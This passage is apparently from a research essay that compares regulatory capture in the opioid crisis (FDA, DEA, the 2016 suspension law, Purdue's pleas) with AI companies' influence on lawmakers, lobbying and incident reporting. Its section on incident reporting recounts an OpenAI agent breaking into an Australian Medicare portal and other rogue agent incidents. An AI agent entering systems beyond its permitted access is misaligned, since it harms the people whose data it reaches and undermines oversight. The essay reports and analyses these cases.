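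The law explains part of the delay between 2003 and 2012. Before 2007, the FDA generally could not order a company to change a label or run a risk-management programme for a drug already on sale. It could threaten to withdraw the drug, but it usually negotiated, as it did with Purdue in 2001. GAO's advice in 2003 was also mild. American Medical News' *Guarding against abuse* (2004) reported that GAO had recommended that the government encourage drug makers to include a plan for monitoring abuse when they applied for approval.

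Congress gave the FDA stronger powers in 2007, including the power to order safety studies. The agency held public meetings on opioid risks in 2009, announced a programme to reduce them in April 2011 and approved it in July 2012, five years after gaining the power to act. The programme centred on training for prescribers, which *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* (Kabella, Apollonio and colleagues, 2025) describes as led by the manufacturers. The next delay was even longer, partly because one of the two large studies the FDA ordered in 2013 did not start recruiting patients until 2017.

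### The 2002 advisory meeting

The FDA had its best early chance to limit opioid marketing on 30 and 31 January 2002, when it convened its Anesthetic and Life Support Drugs Advisory Committee. It asked ten outside experts whether to narrow the approved use of opioids so that companies could no longer promote them for common kinds of chronic pain. By then, most OxyContin prescriptions were for non-cancer pain, so a narrower label would have threatened most of Purdue's market.

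The experts advised against it. Kolodny, citing a 2012 Washington Post investigation, reports that eight of the ten had financial ties to drug companies, including Purdue. Jenkins summarised the meeting for the Senate two weeks later without mentioning those ties. He said members agreed that opioids were essential, that medicine had made great progress in removing the stigma around them, and that restrictions could hurt legitimate patients and undo that progress.

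The experts reasonably feared hurting patients, but a narrower label would have restricted what Purdue could advertise while leaving doctors free to treat individual patients. It might still have made some doctors more reluctant to prescribe the drug and some insurers more reluctant to cover it. The committee had to weigh that risk without any long-term trials of the benefits, six months after the FDA had stated on the label that nobody knew the true rate of addiction.

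Kolodny's count does not show how much money each expert received, how many had ties to Purdue, or whether anyone would have advised differently without the money. Many pain specialists held these views sincerely, and companies tended to fund people who already agreed with them. But the FDA chose the panel, and the eight experts with ties could have outvoted the two without, so the meeting was a poor independent check on the industry's position.

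The FDA was also free to reject the advice. In December 2012 its advisers voted 11 to 2 against approving Zohydro, a long-acting hydrocodone capsule with no protection against crushing, but the agency approved it the following October. It had followed its advisers in 2002, when they favoured wider use. Two decisions are too few to establish a bias, but since the FDA could overrule its advisers, their advice cannot fully explain its inaction in 2002.

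### The FDA's defence

Jenkins told the Senate that FDA had no reason to expect widespread crushing when it approved OxyContin, and the agency has since repeated this. He also noted that the law generally kept FDA from vetting advertisements in advance. He argued that pain disabled millions of Americans and that opioids had shown "extraordinary promise" in some patients, who could work again. Purdue was trying to add a second drug that would block oxycodone if someone crushed the tablet, but ordinary patients would then take a drug they did not need.

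The FDA's defence is strongest for 1995, when the earlier morphine tablet MS Contin had caused few reported problems, and weaker for the years after 2001. It also concerns people who tampered with the tablets, so it has little bearing on patients who became addicted after swallowing them as directed. Kolodny complained in 2020 that the FDA had never investigated the root causes of its errors, and that its top drug official had recently assured a senator that the agency had enforced the law properly. The FDA later commissioned an outside review, which appeared in 2023.

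### Reviewers who went to work for Purdue

Curtis Wright, who had led the FDA's review of OxyContin, left the agency in 1997, worked briefly at another drug company, and joined Purdue in 1998. According to Kolodny, the other principal reviewer also took a job at Purdue after leaving the FDA.

Wright said he did not remember who wrote the label's claim about abuse, which leaves open whether the prospect of a job influenced his work. Taking a job three years after an approval does not prove a bargain, since a company may hire a former reviewer only because he knows what the FDA will demand.

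Such moves are common. Kolodny cites a 2018 investigation by *Science*, which found that of 16 FDA medical reviewers who had left the agency for other jobs, 11 had gone to work for companies they had regulated. This makes Wright's move look less unusual, but it also suggests a wider problem. A reviewer who expects to need an industry job has a reason to avoid making enemies there, even if no company has offered him anything. The head of the FDA's analgesics division later retired and set up a consultancy offering to help drug makers get their products to market.

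### How the DEA set production quotas

Each year the FDA estimates how much oxycodone the country will need. The DEA considers that estimate and sets a total quota for all manufacturers, then gives individual quotas to the companies that produce the raw drug and those that turn it into tablets.

The DEA raised the aggregate quota for oxycodone from 34,482 kilograms in 2002 to 153,750 in 2013, a 346% increase. (Axios' *DOJ watchdog slams DEA for approving large surge in opioid production* (2019) gives 400%, apparently because the 2013 quota was more than 400% of the 2002 one.) The agency lowered the quota slightly over the next three years, then cut it by 27% in 2017. The 2018 quota, 95,692 kilograms, was still almost three times the 2002 level.

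The DEA had been stricter in the early years. It granted Purdue's first quota request in 1996, but as sales soared it demanded more justification and later allowed the company less than it asked for. Officials told GAO that they struggled to set a quota that would supply patients without feeding abuse. One difficulty is that the DEA estimates need partly from past sales, so when marketing persuades doctors to prescribe more, the estimate rises and supports a higher quota.

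The DEA already had the legal power to act sooner. Its rules allowed the administrator to consider "any relevant factor", and Chuck Rosenberg, the acting administrator, made the 2017 cut under those rules. The DEA did not add the opioid epidemic or diversion (the movement of legal drugs into illegal use) to the listed factors until 2018.

According to Axios, many companies later argued in court that they had made only as many pills as the DEA's quotas allowed. But the quotas capped national output without making every shipment lawful, and suppliers had a separate duty to report suspicious orders. CBS News' *Ex-DEA agent* describes how a pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of 392 people, ordered nine million hydrocodone pills in two years.

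### Why the DEA stopped suspending suppliers

The DEA reacted quickly to the first OxyContin reports. In 2001 it drew up its first enforcement plan for a single brand of drug, and over the next two fiscal years it opened 257 investigations and made 302 arrests, according to GAO figures in Drug Policy Facts' *Growth of Federal Oxycontin Investigations and Arrests*. From 2006, Joe Rannazzisi, who ran the DEA's Office of Diversion Control, also pursued the wholesalers that ship pills to pharmacies.

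The agency had two main ways to stop a company or doctor from handling opioids. An order to show cause starts a case for revoking their registration, but they can usually continue business until the administrator rules. That ruling took an average of 302 days after a judge's recommendation between 2010 and 2017. An immediate suspension order takes effect at once, before any hearing, if there is an "imminent danger to public health or safety". The inspector general counted both kinds of order, including those against doctors and pharmacies:

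| Fiscal year | Immediate suspension orders | Orders to show cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 24 | 50 |
| 2009 | 28 | 74 |
| 2010 | 38 | 65 |
| 2011 | 59 | 65 |
| 2012 | 45 | 55 |
| 2013 | 14 | 43 |
| 2014 | 8 | 32 |
| 2015 | 5 | 62 |
| 2016 | 10 | 56 |
| 2017 | 6 | 79 |

Some of the drop in suspensions came from the end of two big operations against Florida "pill mills", clinics that sold prescriptions to almost anyone. Florida accounted for 65 of the 142 suspensions in 2010–2012 and one of the 43 in 2013–2017. Outside Florida, suspensions still fell from an average of about 26 a year to about 8.

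A court case also made the DEA more cautious. In February 2012 a federal judge temporarily blocked its suspension of a distribution centre run by Cardinal Health, one of the three largest wholesalers, because the agency had not shown how Cardinal posed an imminent threat. The judge allowed the suspension once the DEA produced more evidence. According to a DEA lawyer, he also complained that the agency was "cutting corners". A former acting administrator called relations between the DEA's investigators and its lawyers "toxic". In one case, the lawyers declined to act against a doctor accused of trading opioids for sex with addicted patients, partly because the file contained none of the prescriptions.

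Former DEA staff blame industry pressure for the delay. Jonathan Novak, then a DEA lawyer, told CBS News that from 2013 his superiors kept demanding more evidence in cases he thought were clear. He said former colleagues who now worked for drug companies had persuaded his superiors that the DEA would lose in court. The industry and its law firms hired at least 46 DEA employees after the crackdown on wholesalers began, 32 of them from the division that regulated drug companies. Cardinal also hired former Justice Department officials, including a former deputy attorney general, to press the government not to take enforcement action, according to The Intercept's *Opioid Lobbyist Left a Digital Fingerprint on a Campaign by Patient Advocates* (2017).

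These explanations are compatible. A judge had just criticised the DEA's evidence, so a warning from a former colleague would have sounded like good legal advice. Rannazzisi also has an interest in the dispute, because he became a paid expert for the plaintiffs suing the companies. The DEA responded to the criticism by saying it had removed about 900 registrations a year, as quoted in *DEA Whistleblower Blasts Drug Distributors, Congress Over Opioid ‘Collusion’* (Meyer and Smith, 2017).

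### The 2016 law

For decades, Congress left "imminent danger" undefined. The *Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act of 2016* defined it as "a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" of death, serious bodily harm or drug abuse unless the DEA suspended the registration. It also let companies facing an order to show cause submit a corrective plan, and the government could then drop or postpone the case.

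The wholesalers' trade association had been preparing its campaign since 2008, when a draft strategy called for a "champion" in Congress. Higham, Horwitz and colleagues traced the campaign in *Inside the drug industry's plan to defeat the DEA*, using documents from a lawsuit in Cleveland. Linden Barber, a former DEA lawyer who represented drug companies, wrote the first version of the bill. Representatives Tom Marino and Marsha Blackburn introduced it in February 2014. That April, a lobbying firm supplied questions for a hearing, and Blackburn asked Rannazzisi two of them almost word for word.

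The first two versions of the bill failed. The second would have required the DEA to prove that a company had intentionally supplied drugs in a dangerous way, and Attorney General Eric Holder publicly opposed it. The third dropped that requirement. By then both the DEA and the Justice Department had new leaders, and DEA officials thought the bill had too much support to stop. A former Justice official said they accepted the third version as a less bad option. Both chambers passed it without objection, and President Obama signed it on 19 April 2016.

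On the night the Senate passed the bill, Purdue's head of government affairs told colleagues that the company had been "very active in influencing the ultimate definition" of imminent danger. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Prescription-drug abuse legislation signed into law* (2016) described the law as an achievement for the wholesalers' association. The chain drug stores' association, NACDS (2016), said it had also advocated for the law.

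The industry's spending is harder to interpret. *The Drug Industry Triumph Over the DEA* (Higham and Bernstein, 2017) reports more than $102 million in lobbying, but that total includes lobbying on other bills. About $73 million of it came from the main drug makers' association and the pharmacy chain CVS, which both have many other interests. The wholesalers' association spent $3.5 million. Investigative Reporting Workshop's *The opioid epidemic* reports that industry political committees also gave at least $1.5 million to the 23 sponsors of the bill's four versions, an average of about $65,000 each.

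Supporters said the law would protect patients' access to medicine and give companies clearer rules. A 2019 case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia lends this some support. The DEA had suspended a pharmacy's registration over its sales of Subutex and Suboxone, which treat opioid addiction. Fink explains in *Pharmacy Receives DEA Immediate Suspension of Registration* that the judge lifted the suspension because the DEA had not identified any illegal act or any patient who had abused the drugs. Closing such a pharmacy without good evidence could cut patients off from treatment.

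The law was much harder to defend as a rule for wholesalers, whose pills may pass through many hands before they kill someone. Marquette Law School's *Marquette Law Review Article Featured in Prescription Painkiller Exposé* (2017) quotes the DEA's chief administrative law judge, John Mulrooney, and his co-author Katherine Legel, who wrote that if Congress had wanted to end immediate suspensions of manufacturers and wholesalers, "it would be difficult to conceive of a more effective vehicle". Between the law's passage and September 2019, the DEA immediately suspended only one wholesaler, and the Justice Department withdrew that order after two weeks.

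The 2016 law cannot explain the collapse in suspensions, which had mostly happened by 2013, or the rise in prescribing, which had peaked about four years before Obama signed the law. In 2018 Congress tightened oversight of opioid production and distribution through a separate law, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The SUPPORT for Patients and Communities Act (P.L. 115-271)* (2018), but it had still not amended the 2016 law by early 2025.

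### What the inspector general found

The inspector general concluded in 2019 that the DEA had been slow to respond to the epidemic and had made poor use of its powers and data. Some companies reported their sales monthly and others quarterly, so investigators waited until the following year for complete data. About 1,400 manufacturers and wholesalers had to report suspicious orders, but the DEA's central database held reports from only eight. The other reports had gone to local offices, and the DEA could not find them when the inspector general asked for them.

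The DEA also vetted applicants badly. It had 1.7 million registered doctors, pharmacies and companies, and it mostly relied on them to disclose their own criminal records. People could reapply the day after losing their registration, and some got it back. Headquarters set rigid inspection schedules, which left local investigators little time to follow up new leads.

Some of these weaknesses came from the DEA's own choices. A 2011 policy signed by Rannazzisi barred its diversion staff from using the FBI's criminal database to check the employees of registered businesses. The Press Herald quoted a defender of Rannazzisi who thought Washington was making him a scapegoat. Rannazzisi can be right about the industry's influence and still share responsibility for how his office worked.

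### Testing capture against other explanations

The FDA's limited legal powers best explain how Purdue's misleading advertisements reached doctors, because the agency could object only after publication. A shortage of staff made this worse. Van Zee reports that in 2002 the FDA had 39 people to review about 34,000 pieces of promotional material, or roughly three or four per person every working day. But neither problem explains why the FDA was slow to order studies and a risk-management programme after 2007, when it had the power to do so.

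Reliance on company data best explains the FDA's 1995 approval of OxyContin and partly explains the DEA's rising production quotas. The FDA judged the drug by Purdue's trials and by the record of Purdue's earlier morphine tablet. The DEA saw sales growing but had trouble telling how much of the growth came from medical need and how much from marketing.

The division of work between the agencies helps explain why both neglected addiction among ordinary patients. The FDA judged whether OxyContin was safe when patients took it as directed, and treated abuse largely as a problem of crushed tablets. The DEA looked for pills that had left the legal supply. A patient who became addicted through a valid prescription was not an obvious priority for either agency.

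Sincere concern about undertreated pain best explains the advice in 2002. The FDA still cites studies of inadequate pain treatment as the reason opioid use grew in the 1990s. But opioid makers had paid for medical societies, speakers and courses that spread the same view, so a regulator could sincerely hold a belief that the industry had helped make respectable. By Carpenter and Moss's test, this makes capture in 2002 plausible but unproven, because nobody can show that the FDA would have narrowed the label without the industry's efforts.

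The 2016 law comes much closer to meeting the test. The DEA and the Justice Department had said that stopping dangerous shipments quickly was in the public interest. Companies helped draft a law that made this harder and campaigned for it until Congress passed it. They succeeded mainly by influencing Congress, and the DEA then gave way. The clearest evidence of capture therefore concerns a decision made after prescribing had peaked. The case is weaker for the years when the FDA and the DEA could have prevented the most harm.

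## Whether AI companies are capturing their regulators

Drug companies that wanted lenient treatment could try to influence the FDA and the DEA. The United States has no comparable agency for AI companies to capture yet. They can instead influence laws that Congress and the states are still writing, much as opioid wholesalers influenced the 2016 law on DEA suspensions. Carpenter and Moss's three-part test still applies, but a shift in policy is harder to show when so few rules exist.

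### Who can act on AI today

| Body | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Test models that companies choose to share | Cannot demand access or block a release |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Investigate deceptive or unfair business practices and demand documents | Usually cannot fine a company for a first offence |
| California, under a 2025 law called SB 53 | Make large developers publish safety policies and report grave incidents | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
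| New York, under the RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with a new state office in charge | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| European Union, under the AI Act | Demand information, restrict a model, and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Does not approve models before release |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test models by agreement and publish results | Has no legal powers over companies |

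The state fines are tiny for the largest companies. Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, and a $1 million fine is about a millionth of that.

The EU has the strongest powers, but it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models only since August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months. More than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. The Commission said it proposed the delay because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. That was true, so the companies' request alone does not show capture.

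In the United States, the FTC has begun to use its powers. It demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026).

CAISI is weaker than it was. Now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) says the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. This shift threatens the centre's independence from politicians, but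 neither the PBS nor the Reuters report indicates that an AI company asked for it.

### The White House accord

The federal government's main AI policy is a voluntary agreement with technology companies. President Trump and the heads of leading companies announced it on 29 September 2026, and its terms included independent audits and protections against models entering systems without permission, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

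In December the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) accepted dates for their pledges. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

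No date is set for the auditors to finish. A company would meet the deadline even if it hired an auditor on December 31 and then gave it little to examine.

The Super Intelligence Force, the task force that oversees the accord, could hand more of the work to industry. Its chairman, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the government finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it.

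There is documented evidence that AI companies are helping to set the terms of their own oversight, but not that they talked the administration out of anything stricter. Trump wanted rapid AI development anyway, so he may have offered light rules without needing to be persuaded.

### Seventeen experts on how influence works

Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to map the industry's influence on American AI policy in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They asked 17 AI policy experts what capture would look like and how companies might achieve it. The experts worried mainly about missing or weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others. They most often named these channels:

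| Channel | Experts who raised it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying and other direct persuasion |
| Academic capture | 10 | Shaping research through money or access |
| Information management | 9 | Controlling what officials find out |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials deferring to prestigious industry figures |
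| Media capture | 7 | Shaping news coverage |

These numbers measure how many experts mentioned each channel, not how well it works. A different group of 17 might have produced a different order. The study is most useful as a list of channels to investigate, some of which are far easier to examine than others. American law requires companies to report their lobbying, but not whether they persuaded a senator that one risk matters more than another.

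*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives a reason to expect regulatory capture in AI. It argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who recognise how little they know then turn for help to the companies they might regulate.

### What the lobbying figures cover

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Their total since the start of 2024 was about $37 million, roughly half of it spent in 2026.

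Older technology companies still spend more individually. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same three months, the most of any big technology firm (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counts $20 million in spending by 11 technology and AI companies and their trade associations in the first three months of the year. These totals cover some of the same companies, and they include lobbying on matters that have little to do with safety, such as data centres and chip exports.

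The totals also don't show what a company asked for. Anthropic, which campaigns for AI regulation, spent $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, against $2.22 million for OpenAI, according to Financial Times figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. The growth of AI lobbying is *documented*, but connecting it with capture would require tracing a particular request into a particular rule.

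### Election money on both sides

AI companies and their leading figures gave more than $180 million to political groups tied to the industry before the 2026 midterm elections, according to *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026). Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. By early November, AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

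Of the two rival networks, Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its donations for elections, though Amodei personally gave $1 million.

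The two networks spent the most on a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, was running. Sledge counts $21.3 million spent for or against him, or 42% of everything the networks spent on primaries. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million attacking him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

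Leading the Future did no better in the general election. It spent the most, $4.8 million, on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans either network supported also lost. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The New York primary contradicts one advocate's claim to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But a super PAC can influence politicians without winning many races, because a legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores may hesitate to sponsor a similar law. The attempt to buy influence is *documented*, and it is *alleged* to have frightened legislators. It has *not been shown* to have changed a federal AI law.

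### A bill that changed at a company's request

California's SB 1047, from 2024, is a better case for the capture test because its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, named a company that had asked for amendments. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm, and it would have created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee them. It would also have let the attorney general sue a careless developer before anyone was hurt.

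In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to Wiener offering support if he changed the bill. It wanted the state to concentrate on punishing companies whose carelessness caused a disaster, instead of policing their preparations, and it wanted him to drop the new office. On 15 August an Assembly committee approved a set of amendments:

- The attorney general could seek civil penalties only after harm had occurred or when there was an imminent threat to public safety.
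- The Frontier Model Division disappeared.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, in place of the stricter-sounding "reasonable assurance".
- False statements to the state would bring civil penalties, not prosecution for perjury.
- Anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting an openly available model was exempt.

Wiener said he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals, but not all. A few days later Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs". OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them for something risky.

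Carpenter and Moss ask whether policy moved towards the industry's interest and whether the industry caused the change. Policy did move that way, most clearly when the bill lost its dedicated regulator and the power to penalise carelessness early. Wiener's own statement is good evidence that the industry caused this.

The public-interest part of the test is the hardest to apply. Wiener's first draft may not have been what the public needed. Anthropic argued that safety methods were too immature for officials to prescribe, and the exemption for adapted models helped small developers more than Anthropic. Corporate influence over the amendments is documented, but whether it amounts to capture depends on what a good law would have contained, which is disputed. The evidence of capture is weaker still for the veto, since members of Congress, academics and start-ups had also urged Newsom to reject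 the bill.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. It requires large developers to publish and follow safety policies, but not to take reasonable care against catastrophe.

### The fight over state laws

Because the states have acted and Congress has not, a federal law that overrides state rules could remove most of the binding AI regulation in the country. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws and offered to cooperate voluntarily with federal testers in return.

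Two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Amodei argued against the ban in the New York Times. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal those laws.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 as H.R. 9925, would have set up federal oversight of frontier developers while overriding the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups then wrote to the Senate, asking it to keep strong state laws and require independent audits. By then, eleven AI bills had cleared House committees, but none had reached a vote of the full House, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

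*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals for frontier AI that were before Congress by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
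| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government staff inside the companies | Binding standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act is the strictest bill and the only one with a Republican backer, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

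The FRONTIER Act moved away from what OpenAI and Leading the Future wanted on state laws. The industry's campaign to override those laws is *documented*, and so far it has failed. Capture of Congress on this question is *not shown*.

### Staff moves and private investments

People move between AI companies and government. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, that body's first director, left in 2025 and joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who founded Britain's AI Security Institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. He said he would give the money to charity. An official watchdog told him not to lobby the British government for either company until two years after he left office.

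Most AI specialists have worked in the industry, but a government without them would depend even more on what companies told it. The danger, as with Curtis Wright's move from the FDA to Purdue, is that officials may go easy on a possible future employer.

Money can influence officials more directly. Scott Kupor, a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders gave Leading the Future $50 million. David Sacks, an investor, became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025) found that he had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The White House had granted him ethics waivers, and his spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest.

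The job moves and the investments are *documented*. Sacks is *alleged* to have used his position to benefit himself. Nobody has shown that Kelly, Sunak or Kupor changed a decision to please an employer.

### What governments learn, and when

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, broke into an Australian Medicare data portal. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

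By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports. Most dated from May or June. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing them, but it also decided which cases to publish and when. Several governments now set deadlines for serious AI incidents:

| Rule | Time allowed after the company finds out |
|---|---|
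| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

Two months is far longer than any of these limits, but OpenAI did not necessarily break the law. The deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, and OpenAI may have discovered this one well after the break-in.

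The definitions leave a bigger gap. When a developer loses control of a model, California requires a report only if someone is injured or killed or the case meets another narrow condition, such as the model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. An agent that quietly enters a health database might meet none of these conditions. Any required report goes to California's emergency office, which has no duty to pass it to the foreign government whose system the agent entered. The EU's code would probably cover a serious breach, but its reports go to EU officials in Brussels.

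No federal law requires AI developers in general to report such incidents. In October, the Super Intelligence Force told developers to report them and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but no statutory penalty backs that threat.

Opioid wholesalers had a clear legal duty to report suspicious orders, but the DEA still lost track of the reports. With AI, officials often receive no report at all. OpenAI's late notice to Australia is *documented*. It is *not shown* that the company delayed in order to weaken regulation, and investigators would need its internal messages to find out.

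### Warnings that might help the largest companies

Others share LeCun's suspicion that Anthropic's warnings serve its own interests. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation*, published in November 2025, argued that more regulation would keep newcomers out because only Anthropic and other rich companies could afford to comply.

The economics behind this charge are sound. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would lose 0.05% of it, and a start-up with $20 million would lose 25%. But lawmakers can limit the heaviest duties to companies above a revenue threshold. California's apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for which the same cost would be less than 1% of revenue. Such a law does little to stop a start-up, though it could discourage one from growing past the threshold.

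The evidence from the industry's history is mixed. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that shut out competitors, and that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies could also try to sway an AI regulator to protect their own work. Altman is a partial exception to the first point, since he suggested to the Senate in 2023 that the government license powerful models. But in 2025 he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. Time's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) reported that OpenAI had also pressed EU officials in 2022 not to class its general-purpose models as high-risk. A company that mainly wanted to burden its rivals would have had little reason to oppose either measure.

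Anthropic's record is also mixed. Its opposition to the ten-year ban on state laws, which would have spared it from state regulation, supports the view that its warnings are sincere. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

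Both proposals would require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft would let the evaluators certify themselves. One lawyer warned that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The court would weigh the harm to the developer, but the draft doesn't tell it to weigh the harm of allowing the release. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, and Commerce could never set its own safety standards.

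Four months earlier, Amodei had called for a government power to block models that present unacceptable risks. The draft technically contains such a power, but it would be hard to use. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Hashim says the draft has good provisions on company security and on AI systems that do AI research.

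Critics such as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz think Anthropic was protecting itself from a government that had already singled it out. If so, self-interest led it to draft weaker rules, with self-certified audits that would be cheap for start-ups too, which is the opposite of what Reason predicted. Anthropic's attempt to shape federal law is *documented*, as is the gap between its draft and its chief executive's public demand. A scheme to shut out smaller rivals through safety warnings is *alleged*, and the draft is evidence against one.

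## What lawsuits revealed and whether they deter

Lawsuits produced much of the evidence against Purdue. The FDA saw the company's trial data and advertisements, but prosecutors and state lawyers could demand its sales notes and its executives' emails.

### The first guilty plea and the prosecutors' memo

In May 2007 Purdue Frederick, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to the federal felony of misbranding OxyContin with intent to defraud or mislead. It admitted that between December 1995 and June 2001 some of its supervisors and employees had promoted the drug as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers. The company agreed to pay about $600 million. Purdue Pharma could keep selling to federal health programmes because the conviction was against its affiliate.

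Three executives paid another $34.5 million between them and received probation and community service. They pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour that covers managers responsible for a violation whether or not they knew about it, so their pleas did not establish what they had known.

Federal prosecutors in Virginia thought the executives had known a great deal, and set out their evidence in a confidential memo in September 2006. Barry Meier of the New York Times revealed its contents in 2018. The prosecutors believed Purdue had learned of "significant" abuse soon after the 1996 launch and concealed it. Between 1997 and 1999, sales representatives used the words "street value", "crush" or "snort" in 117 notes on their visits to doctors and other medical staff. The prosecutors wanted to charge the three executives with felonies that could have sent them to prison, but senior Justice Department officials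 did not support this, according to lawyers Meier interviewed.

The memo presented only the prosecutors' case, and no jury tested it. The sales notes are better evidence than its conclusions about individuals, because Purdue's own staff wrote them at the time. Purdue's sales force was hearing about crushed tablets at least two years before the FDA removed the label's claim about reduced abuse.

### What Purdue did between its two pleas

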